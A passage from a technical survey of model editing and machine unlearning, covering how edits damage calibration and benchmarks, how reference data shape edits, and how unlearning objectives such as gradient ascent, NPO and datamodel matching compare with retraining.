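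A smaller spread needn't cause errors if the model remains most confident where it is right. To check this, Anand ranked the model's choices by the size of M and calculated the curve of error rate against the share of questions answered, starting with the most confident. The area under this curve rose by 0.107 after the LoRA edits and by 0.102 after 1,000 MEMIT edits, but by only 0.005 after random weight changes of the same size as the LoRA edits. Anand also ran a deliberately difficult test with retrieved documents, in which every search returned a correct document, an outdated one and a misleading one. Accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% with LoRA and 45.4% with MEMIT.

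The LoRA edits left the MMLU score unchanged but raised the model's perplexity from 9.80 to 28.96. Random changes that raised perplexity to 25.97 increased the area under the error curve by 0.088, which is most of the increase that LoRA caused, though they also cut the MMLU score to 37.25%. MEMIT is better evidence that editing causes a distinct kind of harm, because it raised perplexity only to 11.49 yet damaged the ranking more than those random changes did.

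Some editors ruined the model without the usual tests showing it. In Anand's experiments, three of the five combinations of model and method fell to about chance on MMLU after 1,000 edits, while edit success remained at 100% and locality looked normal. The three were AlphaEdit on Qwen, and MEMIT and a more aggressive form of LoRA on Mistral. AlphaEdit's collapse depended on the order of the edits and the batch size. Three orderings of the same edits gave MMLU scores of 27.5%, 24.5% and 51.75%, and larger batches of 200 gave 57.5%, so a single run is weak evidence of how safe an editor is.

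Testing only on clean images can also understate the damage from editing an image model. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of Edited Neural Networks*, edited classifiers for purposes such as recognising vehicles on snow, then tested them on altered images, including blurred ones. Every method they tried made the models less robust, though methods that changed only a small part of the network tended to do less harm.

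### Choosing the reference inputs

For editors that require an exact new value at one layer, the choice of reference text matters even more than the earlier comparison with K-FAC suggests. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, prove that K-FAC's gradient matrix S makes no difference to such an edit. The best edit minimises tr(SΔAΔᵀ) subject to ΔK₁ = R, where K₁ holds the new facts' keys and R the required changes. At the minimum, SΔA = ΛK₁ᵀ for some matrix Λ, so Δ = S⁻¹ΛK₁ᵀA⁻¹. Substituting this into ΔK₁ = R and solving for S⁻¹Λ gives

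Δ = R(K₁ᵀA⁻¹K₁)⁻¹K₁ᵀA⁻¹.

S has cancelled out. The reference text can affect the edit only through A, which records the directions that its activations use.

Wikipedia text leaves out many of the directions that mathematics and code use. After 20,000 AlphaEdit edits, Qwen3-8B scored 10.9% on GSM8K when the preserved keys came from Wikipedia, and 79.9% when they came from text the model generated, starting each sample from one random token. CrispEdit preserved the model's mathematics score with Wikipedia text, but over only 3,000 edits.

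A reference distribution for the Sunak edit should therefore include mathematics, code and ordinary conversation. It should also include questions close to the edit whose answers must stay the same, such as those about Johnson's wife or the capital of the UK. Some prompts should contain passages that contradict what the model learned in training, and others should have misspellings or unusual wording. The contexts should run to the end of complete answers, so that the limit also covers when the model stops. Questions about the new prime minister's spouse or age belong with the edit, where the developer can train the model to give the new answers.

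Finding distant facts that an edit might disturb is harder. Cohen and colleagues point out that changing the capital of France shouldn't affect the population of Poland, but they know of no automatic way to identify all such facts. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) partly addresses this by estimating which of 11,427 facts are likely to affect one another in a given model. On average, its estimates correlated 62.2% more strongly with observed ripple effects than an earlier method's. A developer could add the facts most closely linked to an edit, after removing any that ought to change.

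A broader reference distribution can make edits harder, as Kwon and colleagues found when they made 2,000 MEMIT edits to OLMo-2. Replacing Wikipedia with a sample of the model's original training data lowered the edits' generality from 44.3% to 38.6%, although it raised the model's GSM8K score from 35.2% to 48.5% and its score on a coding test from 14.0% to 23.8%.

The two-weight example shows how this happens. With C = diag(1, 0.01), raising the output by 1 for the key (1, 1) causes a disturbance of at least 1/101, or about 0.01. Suppose adding code to the reference text raises the second entry of C to 0.25. The smallest possible disturbance is then 1/5, or 0.2, so a limit of 0.05, which allowed the edit before, now rules it out.

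But the narrower reference set made the original edit easier by leaving most of its damage out of the calculation. The edit causes a disturbance of about 0.245 on the broader text, and recalculating it for that text reduces this to 0.2. A developer who still wants the edit can keep the new fact outside the weights or raise the limit, preferably with a separate limit for each kind of text so that the average doesn't hide a large loss in one of them.

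## What an unlearned model should resemble

A company that has to remove a patient's letters from a model can try to match a model retrained without them, or it can suppress certain outputs and otherwise change the current model as little as possible. These aims conflict when the retained documents contain some of the same information as the letters.

### When retained data give the fact away

Suppose the letters say that the patient has diabetes, and the retain set includes a blog post in which his sister mentions packing his insulin for a holiday. When someone asks what illness he has, the original model gives "diabetes" a probability of 0.9. A model retrained without the letters could still infer the diagnosis from the blog post, and might give it a probability of 0.3. A company that wants to match the retrained model should aim for 0.3 and no lower.

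For output suppression, the company chooses a ceiling on the probability of "diabetes", such as 0.01. Among predictions within that ceiling, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the present model gives "diabetes" exactly 0.01 and multiplies the probability of every other answer by 9.9. The retrained model might not keep the other answers in the same proportion to one another, because the letters may have affected them too.

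The same conflict arises with copyrighted text. In a blog post on unlearning, Georgiev, Park and colleagues quote a line from a Harry Potter book: "He made several important telephone calls and shouted a bit more". A model that had never seen the books might still produce such a line, because many other texts contain similar ones. Training a model to fail on everything in the books would also damage its ordinary English.

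### What queries can reveal

If a model's outputs match the retrained model's exactly, nobody can use them to learn about the letters. In *Forgetting Outside the Box*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2020) bound how much an attacker can learn when the match is imperfect. They measure what the attacker learns as mutual information, which is how much seeing the outputs reduces uncertainty about the forget set.

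An attacker who sees only outputs can't learn more than one who has the weights, because the outputs depend on the forget set only through the weights. The information in the outputs is also no greater than the average KL divergence between the unlearned model's outputs and those of a reference model trained without the forget set. Golatkar and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the weights of both models, which gives the divergence a simple form. If the noise affects both models equally, the bounds are

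- for an attacker with the weights, ΔwᵀΣ⁻¹Δw;
- for an attacker with the outputs, Δfᵀ(JΣJᵀ)⁻¹Δf.

Before noise is added, the unlearned model differs from the retrained model by Δw in its weights and Δf in its outputs. Σ is the covariance of the noise in the weights, and J is the Jacobian, so JΣJᵀ is the covariance of the resulting noise in the outputs.

Suppose unlearning leaves the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with w₁ too high by 0.1 and w₂ exactly right. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 on w₁ and 1 on w₂.

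| What the attacker sees | Output difference | Variance of output noise | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Output at (1, 1) | 0.1 | 1.0001 | 0.01 |
| Output at (1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 100 |
| Both weights | | | 100 |

The error in the weights is the same in every row, but it doesn't affect the output at (0, 1), so that query reveals nothing. Similarly, a large network's weights can be far from the retrained model's while its outputs are close. In experiments, Golatkar and colleagues found a much lower bound for one query than for the full weights at the same test error.

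The queries (1, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same output difference, but the bound for the second is about 10,000 times as high because the noise hardly affects its output. Golatkar and colleagues warn that an attacker could look for such queries, so similar outputs on ordinary inputs don't guarantee that little information can leak. They also found that queries using the forgotten images revealed more than queries using other images.

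### Jumping to the retrained weights

To get close to the retrained model, Golatkar and colleagues treat a fine-tuned network as linear in its weights around their pretrained values. With squared error, the end point of training then has an exact formula, both with and without the forget set. The difference between the two end points is the update

Δw = P · ∇f(forget set)ᵀ · M · V.

The columns of ∇f(forget set)ᵀ are the gradients of the outputs on the forgotten examples. P removes the part of each gradient that would change outputs on retained examples, and M and V determine how far to move in each remaining direction. The projection is necessary because both end points fit the retained examples perfectly, so moving from one to the other can't change the outputs on those examples. After the update, the method adds noise to account for errors in the linear approximation, mostly in directions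 that barely affect retained outputs.

Golatkar and colleagues tested the method on small image classifiers fine-tuned on 500 images, of which they removed 25. An attack that predicts whether an image was in the training set then did about as well on the forgotten images as it did on a retrained model. An earlier method that relied on noise alone needed so much of it that errors on retained images rose sharply.

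Calculating P directly requires a matrix with a row and a column for every class of every retained image. This matrix has about 5.6 million entries for the 475 retained images and five classes, but would have 250 billion for CIFAR-10's full training set of 50,000 images and ten classes.

### Influence functions and the objective they solve

Influence functions also estimate the effect of removing an example from the weights of a trained model. At the minimum of the average loss over N examples, the gradient is zero. Removing example z leaves a gradient of −∇ℓ(z)/N, and one step towards the new minimum gives

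θ_new ≈ θ + H⁻¹∇ℓ(z)/N,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss.

Suppose the model is a single number θ fitted to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10, with half the squared error as the loss. The best θ is the mean, 4. For the example 10, the gradient is 4 − 10 = −6 and H is 1, so the influence estimate of θ without that example is 4 − 6/4 = 2.5. Retraining on 1, 2 and 3 gives 2. The estimate differs because it uses the curvature of the loss on all four examples, and the error shrinks as N grows.

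In neural networks, influence estimates often disagree with retraining much more than this, and instead come close to the output-limited model that Bae and colleagues compared them with. That model, which they call the proximal Bregman response function, minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ B(f(xᵢ, θ), f(xᵢ, θ₀)) − ℓ(z, θ)/N + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖².

B is the Bregman divergence between new and old outputs on the training data. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses the same formulation for language models, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) also uses it.

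Bae and colleagues divided the disagreement with retraining into five parts and measured each on tasks ranging from regression to language modelling. Three parts accounted for most of it:

- Retraining from the original starting point can reach a different solution from training that continues from θ₀.
- Damping keeps the weights close to θ₀.
- Many networks stop training early, so part of what retraining changes comes simply from training for longer.

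The errors from linearizing the problem and solving it approximately were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Starting the retraining from θ₀ didn't fix the disagreement. On five digit classifiers, the correlation between influence estimates and this retraining ranged from −0.28 to 0.51.

### When limiting output change reproduces retraining

For the mean of four numbers, with λ = 0, the objective of Bae and colleagues becomes ½(θ − 4)² − ⅛(θ − 10)². It is minimized at θ = 2, the retrained value. A limit on output change can therefore lead to the retrained model, at least in simple cases.

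Khan and Swaroop (2021), in *Knowledge-Adaptation Priors*, prove this for a broader class of models that includes logistic regression. Their penalty combines changes in outputs and weights:

K(θ) = Σᵢ B(f(xᵢ, θ), f(xᵢ, θ₀)) + (δ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖².

The developer minimises K plus the loss on an example to add it, or K minus that loss to remove it. Both give exactly the retrained model if the original training used the weight penalty (δ/2)‖θ‖² and reached its minimum, and the sum covers every training input.

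The proof compares gradients. If φᵢ is the feature vector for input i, hᵢ(θ) the prediction and yᵢ the label, then

∇K = Σᵢ φᵢ(hᵢ(θ) − hᵢ(θ₀)) + δ(θ − θ₀)
= [Σᵢ φᵢ(hᵢ(θ) − yᵢ) + δθ] − [Σᵢ φᵢ(hᵢ(θ₀) − yᵢ) + δθ₀].

The last bracket is the gradient of the original training loss at θ₀, which is zero. K therefore has the same gradient as the original loss, and subtracting the loss on the removed example leaves the loss on the retained data.

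The sum has to include the removed example. In the case of the mean, if the sum covered only 1, 2 and 3, the minimum would be at 1 instead of 2. Penalising output change on the removed example keeps the removal from going too far. The reference distribution that best protects other outputs therefore isn't necessarily the best one for matching a retrained model.

In a deep network, the φᵢ change with the weights, so the last bracket is no longer zero. The leftover term is larger for examples that the original model fitted badly. Storing every input also makes the method about as slow as retraining, so Khan and Swaroop usually kept a small set of inputs on which the model was uncertain, which often worked much better than a random set.

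Using 2 to 5% of the past data, a small network that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even mostly matched the accuracy of full retraining. When a larger network for CIFAR-10 was updated with added data, a gap remained even with half the past data stored, although rescaling the old predictions reduced it. Two models with equal accuracy can give different outputs, so these results are only indirect evidence that the updated models match retrained ones.

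### Predicting the retrained outputs

Many unlearning methods use gradient ascent to raise the loss on the forget set, while training on retained data to protect other outputs. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem of missing targets with this approach. The loss on each forgotten example should rise only to its value under the retrained model, but the developer doesn't know that value. With SCRUB, a popular method of this kind, examples reached their targets at different times and often then overshot them, so no single stopping time suited them all. The loss may also need to rise on retained examples that resemble forgotten ones.

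Their method, datamodel matching, first predicts what the retrained model would output. A datamodel is a linear formula for one output of a model, with a coefficient βᵢ(x) for the effect of each training example i on the output at x. To fit the coefficients, the developer trains many models on random parts of the training set and runs a regression. The predicted output without the forget set F is then

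h(x) = f(x, θ₀) − Σ_{i∈F} βᵢ(x).

If an image classifier's score on a forgotten image is 4.0, and the coefficients are 1.5 for the image itself and 0.5 in total for other forgotten images, the target is 4.0 − 1.5 − 0.5 = 2.0. The developer then fine-tunes the model to minimise (f(x, θ) − h(x))² on the forget set and a sample of the retain set. Leaving out the effects of other forgotten images made little difference when the forget set was random, but worked much worse when the forgotten images were related.

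To evaluate unlearning, Georgiev and colleagues trained 100 models without the forget set and produced 100 unlearned models. For each input, they compared the two groups' distributions of margins, which measure how strongly a classifier favours the correct class. Their metric, KLoM, is the KL divergence between these distributions, so zero means a perfect match. An earlier test compared an unlearned model's outputs on forgotten images with its outputs on unseen images. A random classifier would pass that test because it treats both sets alike, but it would score badly on KLoM.

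Georgiev and colleagues first tested the matching step with outputs from retrained models. On CIFAR-10 and a 17-class subset of ImageNet, it came close to the retrained models' behaviour using less than 5% of the computation of full retraining. Partial retraining needed more than 60% of that computation to do as well on the forget set. Predicted outputs worked nearly as well as outputs from retrained models. Earlier methods often scored worse than leaving the model unchanged. The unlearned models still differed from retrained ones on some retained images, possibly because fine-tuning reversed some of the original overfitting.

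Unlearning has to match the retrained model on the forget set as well as on the retained examples. In a linear regression with 100 examples and 400 weights, five examples were removed, and less than 0.01% of the weight change needed to reach the retrained model lay in directions that affect retained outputs. Matching on retained examples alone therefore made almost no progress toward the retrained model.

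The 5% figure excludes the computation needed to fit the datamodels, for which Georgiev and colleagues trained between 1,000 and 40,000 models. A developer can reuse the datamodels for later deletion requests, though they may become inaccurate after many updates. A faster method of estimating the coefficients took about a thousandth of the computation and still beat earlier methods, but did worse than regression. Even the estimates that need the least computation take about as much as training the original model, and extending the method to a language model would require predictions for every possible token.

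### The smallest change that moves towards the retained data

Dine and Furon (2026), in *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy Based Unlearning*, start from the present model's predictions, f, and look for the smallest departure that brings them closer to the retained data. Let p be the true distribution of answers to a given input in all the data, and p_r the distribution in the retained data. They choose new predictions q to minimise

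KL(q‖f) subject to KL(q‖p_r) ≤ KL(q‖p).

The difference KL(q‖p) − KL(q‖p_r) equals Σ q · ln(p_r/p), because the terms in q · ln q cancel. The constraint requires this sum to be at least zero. Adding it with a multiplier η ≥ 0, and a second multiplier ν to keep the probabilities summing to 1, gives

Σ q · ln(q/f) − η Σ q · ln(p_r/p) + ν Σ q.

Setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero gives ln(q/f) + 1 − η · ln(p_r/p) + ν = 0, so

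q ∝ f · (p_r/p)^η.

Answers that are less common without the forget set become less probable, and η controls by how much. For example, suppose the original model has learned p exactly, so f = p. The answer "diabetes" for the patient's illness has a probability of 0.9 under both f and p, and 0.3 under p_r.

| η | Probability of "diabetes" | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | Present model |
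| 0.53 | 0.64 | Smallest change that meets the constraint |
| 1 | 0.30 | Retrained model |
| 2 | 0.02 | Suppression beyond the retrained model |

The strict solution is about halfway to the retrained model, where q is equally far from p and p_r. Dine and Furon choose η to bring q closer to p_r.

Neither p nor p_r is known, so they replace both with proxies, p̂ and p̂_r, which are simple statistical models of the data. The average KL divergence from p_r to the new predictions is then

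E[KL(p_r‖f)] + Z(η) + η · (E[KL(p_r‖p̂_r)] − E[KL(p_r‖p̂)]),

where Z(η) is the average of ln Σ f · (p̂_r/p̂)^η. Z is zero at η = 0. If it falls at first, it later rises back to zero at a value that Dine and Furon call η_max. Up to that point, Z can't be positive, so the predictions move closer to p_r, provided that p̂_r describes the retained distribution better than p̂ does. With exact proxies and f = p, η_max is 1 and the result is p_r itself. The method can test the condition on the proxies only for retained data, and it leaves the model unchanged if the test fails.

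Dine and Furon tested this on a classifier that sorts CIFAR-10 images into vehicles and animals, and removed the airplanes from its training data. Their LDA-2C proxy models the retained and forgotten images of each class as separate Gaussians with a shared covariance. Each method could run for up to 10% of the time retraining takes.

| Model | Airplanes classed as vehicles | Test accuracy | KL from retrained model on airplanes (nats) |
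|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.0% | 99.8% | 5.0 |
| Retrained | 59.1% | 95.8% | 0.010 (between two retrained models) |
| LDA-2C | 61.9% | 96.3% | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuning on retained images | 95.7% | 99.5% | 2.7 |
| SCRUB | 4.1% | 90.2% | 29 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0% | 60.8% | About 2,400 |

The retrained model still recognised most airplanes as vehicles, presumably because it had learned from cars, ships and trucks. Gradient ascent's outputs were by far the least like the retrained model's, although it would look like the best method if the aim were to make the classifier fail on airplanes. LDA-2C came much closer to the retrained model, but its KL divergence was still 48 times the difference between two retrained models. Its guarantee covers only the average over inputs, so it doesn't rule out a large error on a question about one patient.

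### The dispute over retraining as the standard

Two position papers from 2026 disagree about which standard unlearning should meet. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for matching a retrained model. They object that tests of output suppression can miss what a model has learned from the forget set. Suppose a developer trained a model on worked mathematics solutions without permission. Making the model fail on those problems may leave it with the general problem-solving ability it gained from the solutions. By their standard, the model should keep that ability only if a model retrained without the solutions would also have it.

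Deciding what to suppress is as hard for simple facts as for bomb-making. If a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, someone must decide whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Scoring unlearning by how often the model fails to answer correctly can be misleading, because a model that refuses every question gets a perfect score, whereas a model retrained without the targeted data would often give a partly correct answer.

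Alkhatib and colleagues want statistical guarantees on outputs instead. They favour a model that trained on a person's data but comes with a guarantee against revealing private facts about them over one that never trained on the data but might reveal such facts. Retrained models can reproduce copyrighted text they never saw, and a model's owner can forge a training record to make it look as if certain data was never used. Most unlearning methods also have to compare their results with a retrained model, which requires the computation they were meant to avoid.

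They use conformal prediction as their example of a guarantee. A developer scores how badly a classifier's predictions fit the labels of 999 new examples, and takes the 900th-lowest score as a cutoff. For each later input, the system returns every label that scores no higher than the cutoff. The correct label will be among them at least 90% of the time, no matter which classifier is used. A similar guarantee for unlearning might limit how often a model reveals private information. But conformal prediction assumes that later inputs come from the same source as the 999 examples, and an attacker searching for the patient's letters would choose inputs very different from those examples.

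The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Alkhatib and colleagues mainly criticise closeness in weights, whereas the definition that Yoon and colleagues defend also allows comparisons of outputs. Yoon and colleagues also accept that suppression is useful in practice. They still disagree about whether matching a retrained model is enough, and the answer depends on the request. If the patient objects to the company's use of his letters, matching the retrained model is the right aim, but if he objects to the model revealing his diabetes, a probability of 0.3 is too high.

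The company could also add the sister's blog post to the forget set, so that a retrained model would no longer have that clue. Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, study how much data a developer has to delete for this to work. They require the remaining data, with distribution p, to be far from the unwanted distribution p₁ and close to the wanted one p₂:

KL(p₁‖p) ≥ α and KL(p₂‖p) ≤ ε.

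For Gaussian distributions with the same covariance, the smallest possible ε is (√α − √KL(p₁‖p₂))² once α exceeds KL(p₁‖p₂). If KL(p₁‖p₂) is 4, the developer can reach α = 4 with no loss on the wanted data (ε = 0), but α = 9 requires ε = 1. A model can keep much of its accuracy on unwanted data even after many of those examples are deleted. To halve a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on cats, Allouah and colleagues had to delete 80% of the cat images when choosing at random, or 50% when choosing the most distinctive ones.

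## Unlearning with retention penalties and with Gauss-Newton steps

Datamodel matching gives the unlearned model a target for every output, but predicting those targets for a language model would take too much computation. Most unlearning methods for language models do without targets and minimise a sum of two losses,

L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + λ · L_retain(θ).

The forgetting term falls as the model moves away from the forget set. The retention term rises as the model gets worse on retained data or changes its behaviour there. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two terms.

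| Method | What the forgetting term does | Retention term |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Lowers the log-probability of forgotten answers | None |
| Gradient difference | Same | Ordinary training loss on retained examples |
| KL minimisation | Same | KL divergence between old and new outputs on retained examples |
| SCRUB | Raises the KL divergence from the original model on forgotten examples | The same divergence on retained examples, plus training loss |
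| NPO | Lowers the probability of forgotten answers relative to the original model, with diminishing force | None in its basic form |
| SimNPO | Lowers the average log-probability per token, with diminishing force | None in its basic form |
| RMU | Pushes activations on forgotten text towards a random vector | Squared change in activations on retained text |
| ELM | Steers predictions on forgotten text towards harmless, fluent ones | KL divergence on retained text |

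Gradient difference trains the model to answer retained examples correctly, but the outputs can still change in other ways. KL minimisation penalises function-space distance directly, though researchers disagree about the direction of the KL divergence. Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, put the original model first and call this the standard choice, while Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBURN*, put the new model first. Both papers credit the KL term to the same earlier work.

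In SCRUB, the original model acts as the teacher, and a student model learns to agree with it on retained examples and disagree on forgotten ones. BadTeacher instead uses an untrained network as the teacher for the forget set. *Unified Gradient-Based Machine Unlearning with Remain Geometry Enhancement* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) likens this to a weighted form of gradient ascent, since it also raises the loss on forgotten examples.

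### Why gradient ascent runs away

Suppose a classifier has two labels and one score z, and gives the label it should forget a probability of σ(z), where σ is the logistic function. If that probability starts at 0.9, z is about 2.2. Each step of gradient ascent lowers z by the learning rate times 1 − σ(z). As the probability approaches zero, 1 − σ(z) approaches 1, so z keeps falling by about the learning rate at each step.

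With a learning rate of 0.1, the probability falls below 1% after about 160 steps. z keeps falling, to about −89 after 1,000 steps and −989 after 10,000, but this further decrease adds almost nothing to forgetting. In a large network, the weights that lower z also affect other outputs, so the extra steps damage those outputs. A retention penalty may not prevent this, because the forgetting term has no lower limit and can eventually outweigh the penalty for any fixed λ.

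Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that running gradient ascent on a language model soon reduced its general abilities to zero and made it produce gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. Stopping early helped, but the best stopping point varied between tasks without a clear pattern.

Their method, NPO, adapts a technique for training models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It treats each forgotten answer as a rejected one and has no preferred answer. If ρ is the probability of the forgotten answer under the current model divided by its probability under the original, the loss is

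(2/β) · ln(1 + ρ^β),

averaged over the forget set. This loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by

2ρ^β / (1 + ρ^β).

The multiplier starts at 1. With β = 1, it falls to 0.18 once the answer is a tenth as likely as before, so examples the model has already forgotten hardly affect the weights. In the two-label example, NPO takes about 630 steps to bring the probability below 1%, but z is only −5.2 after 1,000 steps and −7.7 after 10,000. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally, for logistic regression, that the distance from the starting model grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but logarithmically under NPO. As β approaches zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent.

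### Forgetting invented authors

Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), which has 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. A developer fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 pairs and then tries to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. No other text mentions these people, so fine-tuning a fresh copy of the model on the remaining authors gives a retrained model for comparison.

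TOFU measures forgetting using the truth ratio. For each question about a forgotten author, the truth ratio is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of the right one, adjusted for length. If wrong answers average 0.2 per token and the right one 0.8, the ratio is 0.25. A model never trained on the author might give a ratio near 1. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the unlearned model's ratios with the retrained model's, and its p-value is the *forget quality*. Zhang and colleagues count a forget quality above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

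The p-value depends on both the number of questions and how alike the models are. If the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions is 0.15, the p-value is about 0.76 with 40 questions and 0.002 with 300. The test also pools all the questions, so two models can have the same distribution of ratios even if their ratios differ for every author.

*Model utility* covers questions about the retained authors, real authors and general facts. For each of these three groups, TOFU records the probability of the right answer, the truth ratio and the ROUGE score, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording the model reproduces. Utility is the harmonic mean of the nine numbers, so one very low score pulls it down sharply.

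When Llama-2-7B-chat was trained to forget 10% of the authors, NPO with a retention loss was the only method that exceeded 0.05 in forget quality while keeping most of the model's utility. Zhang and colleagues were surprised that the retention loss also improved forgetting. Raising its weight from 0 to 2 increased forget quality, but a weight of 5 lowered it again. They suggest that the retained examples preserve the usual form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, so the model gives fluent wrong answers, as a retrained model would. Models trained to say "I don't know" about the forgotten authors also tended to say it when asked common-sense questions.

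### Newer forgetting terms

NPO's multiplier is 1 for every example at the start, whether the original model had memorised the answer or barely knew it. *Simplicity Prevails* (2024) blames the comparison with the original model for this kind of problem and introduces SimNPO, which drops it. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives the loss as

−(2/β) · ln σ(−βa − γ),

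where a is the average log-probability per token of the forgotten answer and γ is a margin. Differentiating with respect to a gives a multiplier of 2σ(βa + γ). With β = 2.5 and γ = 0, an answer whose tokens typically have a probability of 0.9 gets a multiplier of 0.87, while one with typical probabilities of 0.1 gets 0.006. SimNPO therefore concentrates on what the model still remembers.

CALIBURN applies the same idea to each token. It replaces the original model's probability with 1 minus the current model's probability, which saves the memory needed for a second copy of the model. With β = 1, the multiplier equals the token's current probability, so a token at 0.9 gets 90 times the multiplier of one at 0.01.

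Wu and Zhou select tokens by how much they depend on the facts to be forgotten. They mask the nouns in each question and measure how much the log-probability of each answer token changes. In an answer about where someone was born, it should change much more for the city than for "was". They combine this score with the model's uncertainty about the token, then apply the forgetting loss only to the highest-scoring tokens or give those tokens more weight. A forward KL penalty protects the retained data. On TOFU and a test of hazardous knowledge, these versions of gradient ascent, NPO and RMU generally forgot more and did less damage than the originals.

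### Hard limits and null spaces

All these methods still require the developer to choose λ. Khalafi, Ribeiro and Ding (2026), in *Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, replace it with a hard limit for models that generate images. Their limit applies to forgetting rather than to retention. One version minimises KL(p‖q), the divergence of the new model p from the original q, subject to

KL(p‖q_u) ≥ b,

where q_u is the distribution of unwanted images. Another version instead limits how likely the new model's images are, on average, under q_u. The solutions are

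- p ∝ q^(1/(1−λ)) / q_u^(λ/(1−λ)) for the KL limit, with λ between 0 and 1;
- p ∝ q · exp(−λq_u) for the likelihood limit.

Suppose a model asked for a cowboy draws him alone 50% of the time, with a lasso 30% and on a horse 20%. Among the unwanted horse images, these shares are 5%, 5% and 90%. With λ = 0.5, the KL limit changes the model's shares to 73%, 26% and 0.7%. A likelihood limit that cuts the horse share to the same 0.7% changes the other two to 62% and 37%, which keeps their original ratio of 5 to 3, while the KL limit does not.

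The training program alternates between adjusting the model and adjusting λ, with a separate λ for each thing to forget. Khalafi and colleagues used a third version, based on forward KL, to remove three memorised faces from an image generator. This version gave more weight to faces that were harder to remove, and it changed the model less than an equal-weight method did at the same level of forgetting. They warn that a real network may not be able to represent the ideal solution, especially when wanted and unwanted images have much in common.

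Limits on the retention side mostly take the form of null-space projections borrowed from model editing. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) trains two small matrices, A and B, and changes a layer's weights by

ΔW = c · BAP,

where c is a constant and P removes the directions that retained inputs use. As in CurvDelta, this keeps the update within the allowed directions whatever the optimizer does. *Machine Unlearning via Null Space Calibration* (2024) used a null space to unlearn in classifiers, and *Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* (2026) does so in the visual part of models that read both images and text. *Nullify* (2026) leaves the weights unchanged and instead adds a correction to the model's hidden states for each prompt. The matrix behind the correction comes from a formula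 that needs only one run of the model on each forgotten and retained prompt.

As with AlphaEdit, the null space is usually only approximate. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) points out that the projection also limits how much the model can forget. Suppose retained inputs produce the activation (1, 0) and a forgotten input produces (1, 0.1). After projection, the update can use only the 0.1, so changing the layer's output by 1 requires a weight change of 10. If the forgotten input produced exactly (1, 0), the model couldn't forget it at all.

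### Editors as unlearning methods

An editor can also unlearn a fact by replacing the model's answer with a refusal. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Editing as Unlearning*, tested five editors this way. They tried to remove 40 of 217 facts that models had learned in pretraining and, in a separate test, 20 of 400 facts about invented contracts that they had taught the models by fine-tuning. The table gives ROUGE scores for Llama2-7B, which scored 0.82 on the pretrained facts and 1.00 on the contracts before unlearning. A good method scores low on the facts to be forgotten and high on those to be retained.

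| Method | Pretrained: forgotten | Pretrained: retained | Contracts: forgotten | Contracts: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| KL minimisation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GRACE | 0.65 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

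AlphaEdit best balanced forgetting and retention on pretrained facts, although gradient difference had the advantage of training on retained examples. On the contracts, AlphaEdit erased most of what it should have kept, perhaps because the contracts resemble one another and their keys overlap. Li and colleagues suggest that models may store fine-tuned facts differently from pretrained ones. The results also depend on the model. WISE reduced Mistral-7B's score on retained pretrained facts from about 0.86 to 0.13.

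ROME ruined Llama2-7B because it made too many edits in sequence. Since all the questions to be forgotten can have the same answer, Li and colleagues joined five questions into one prompt with a single refusal, which reduced 80 edits to 16. ROME then did almost as well as AlphaEdit. They also had the model write its own refusals, so that each mentioned the subject of the question. This helped AlphaEdit, which had sometimes left the model producing strange tokens instead of an answer.

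Training a model to refuse is output suppression, and it makes the model less like a retrained model if the retrained model would guess. When McKinney and colleagues asked a retrained TOFU model for the full name of a forgotten author born in Karachi, it output a made-up name, Raza Ali.

### Using the curvature of the retained data

An unlearned model can have similar losses to a retrained model on the forget and retain sets and still give different outputs. *Loss is Not Behavior* (Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail, 2026) traces the remaining difference to two matrices. One describes how strongly the forgotten examples affect their own outputs, and the other how strongly they affect the outputs on retained examples. A developer can calculate both in advance to judge which kind of method is likely to work. Existing methods only partly account for these effects.

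Some methods do so by using the curvature of the retained data. SOUL uses a diagonal matrix, which ignores interactions between weights. Huang and colleagues derive an update that includes these interactions. They look for the small step that most reduces the KL divergence from the retrained model's outputs, while limiting the KL change on retained data. With H_r as the curvature of the loss on retained data and H_f as that on forgotten data, the step is proportional to

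H_r⁻¹ · [H_f H_r⁻¹] · g,

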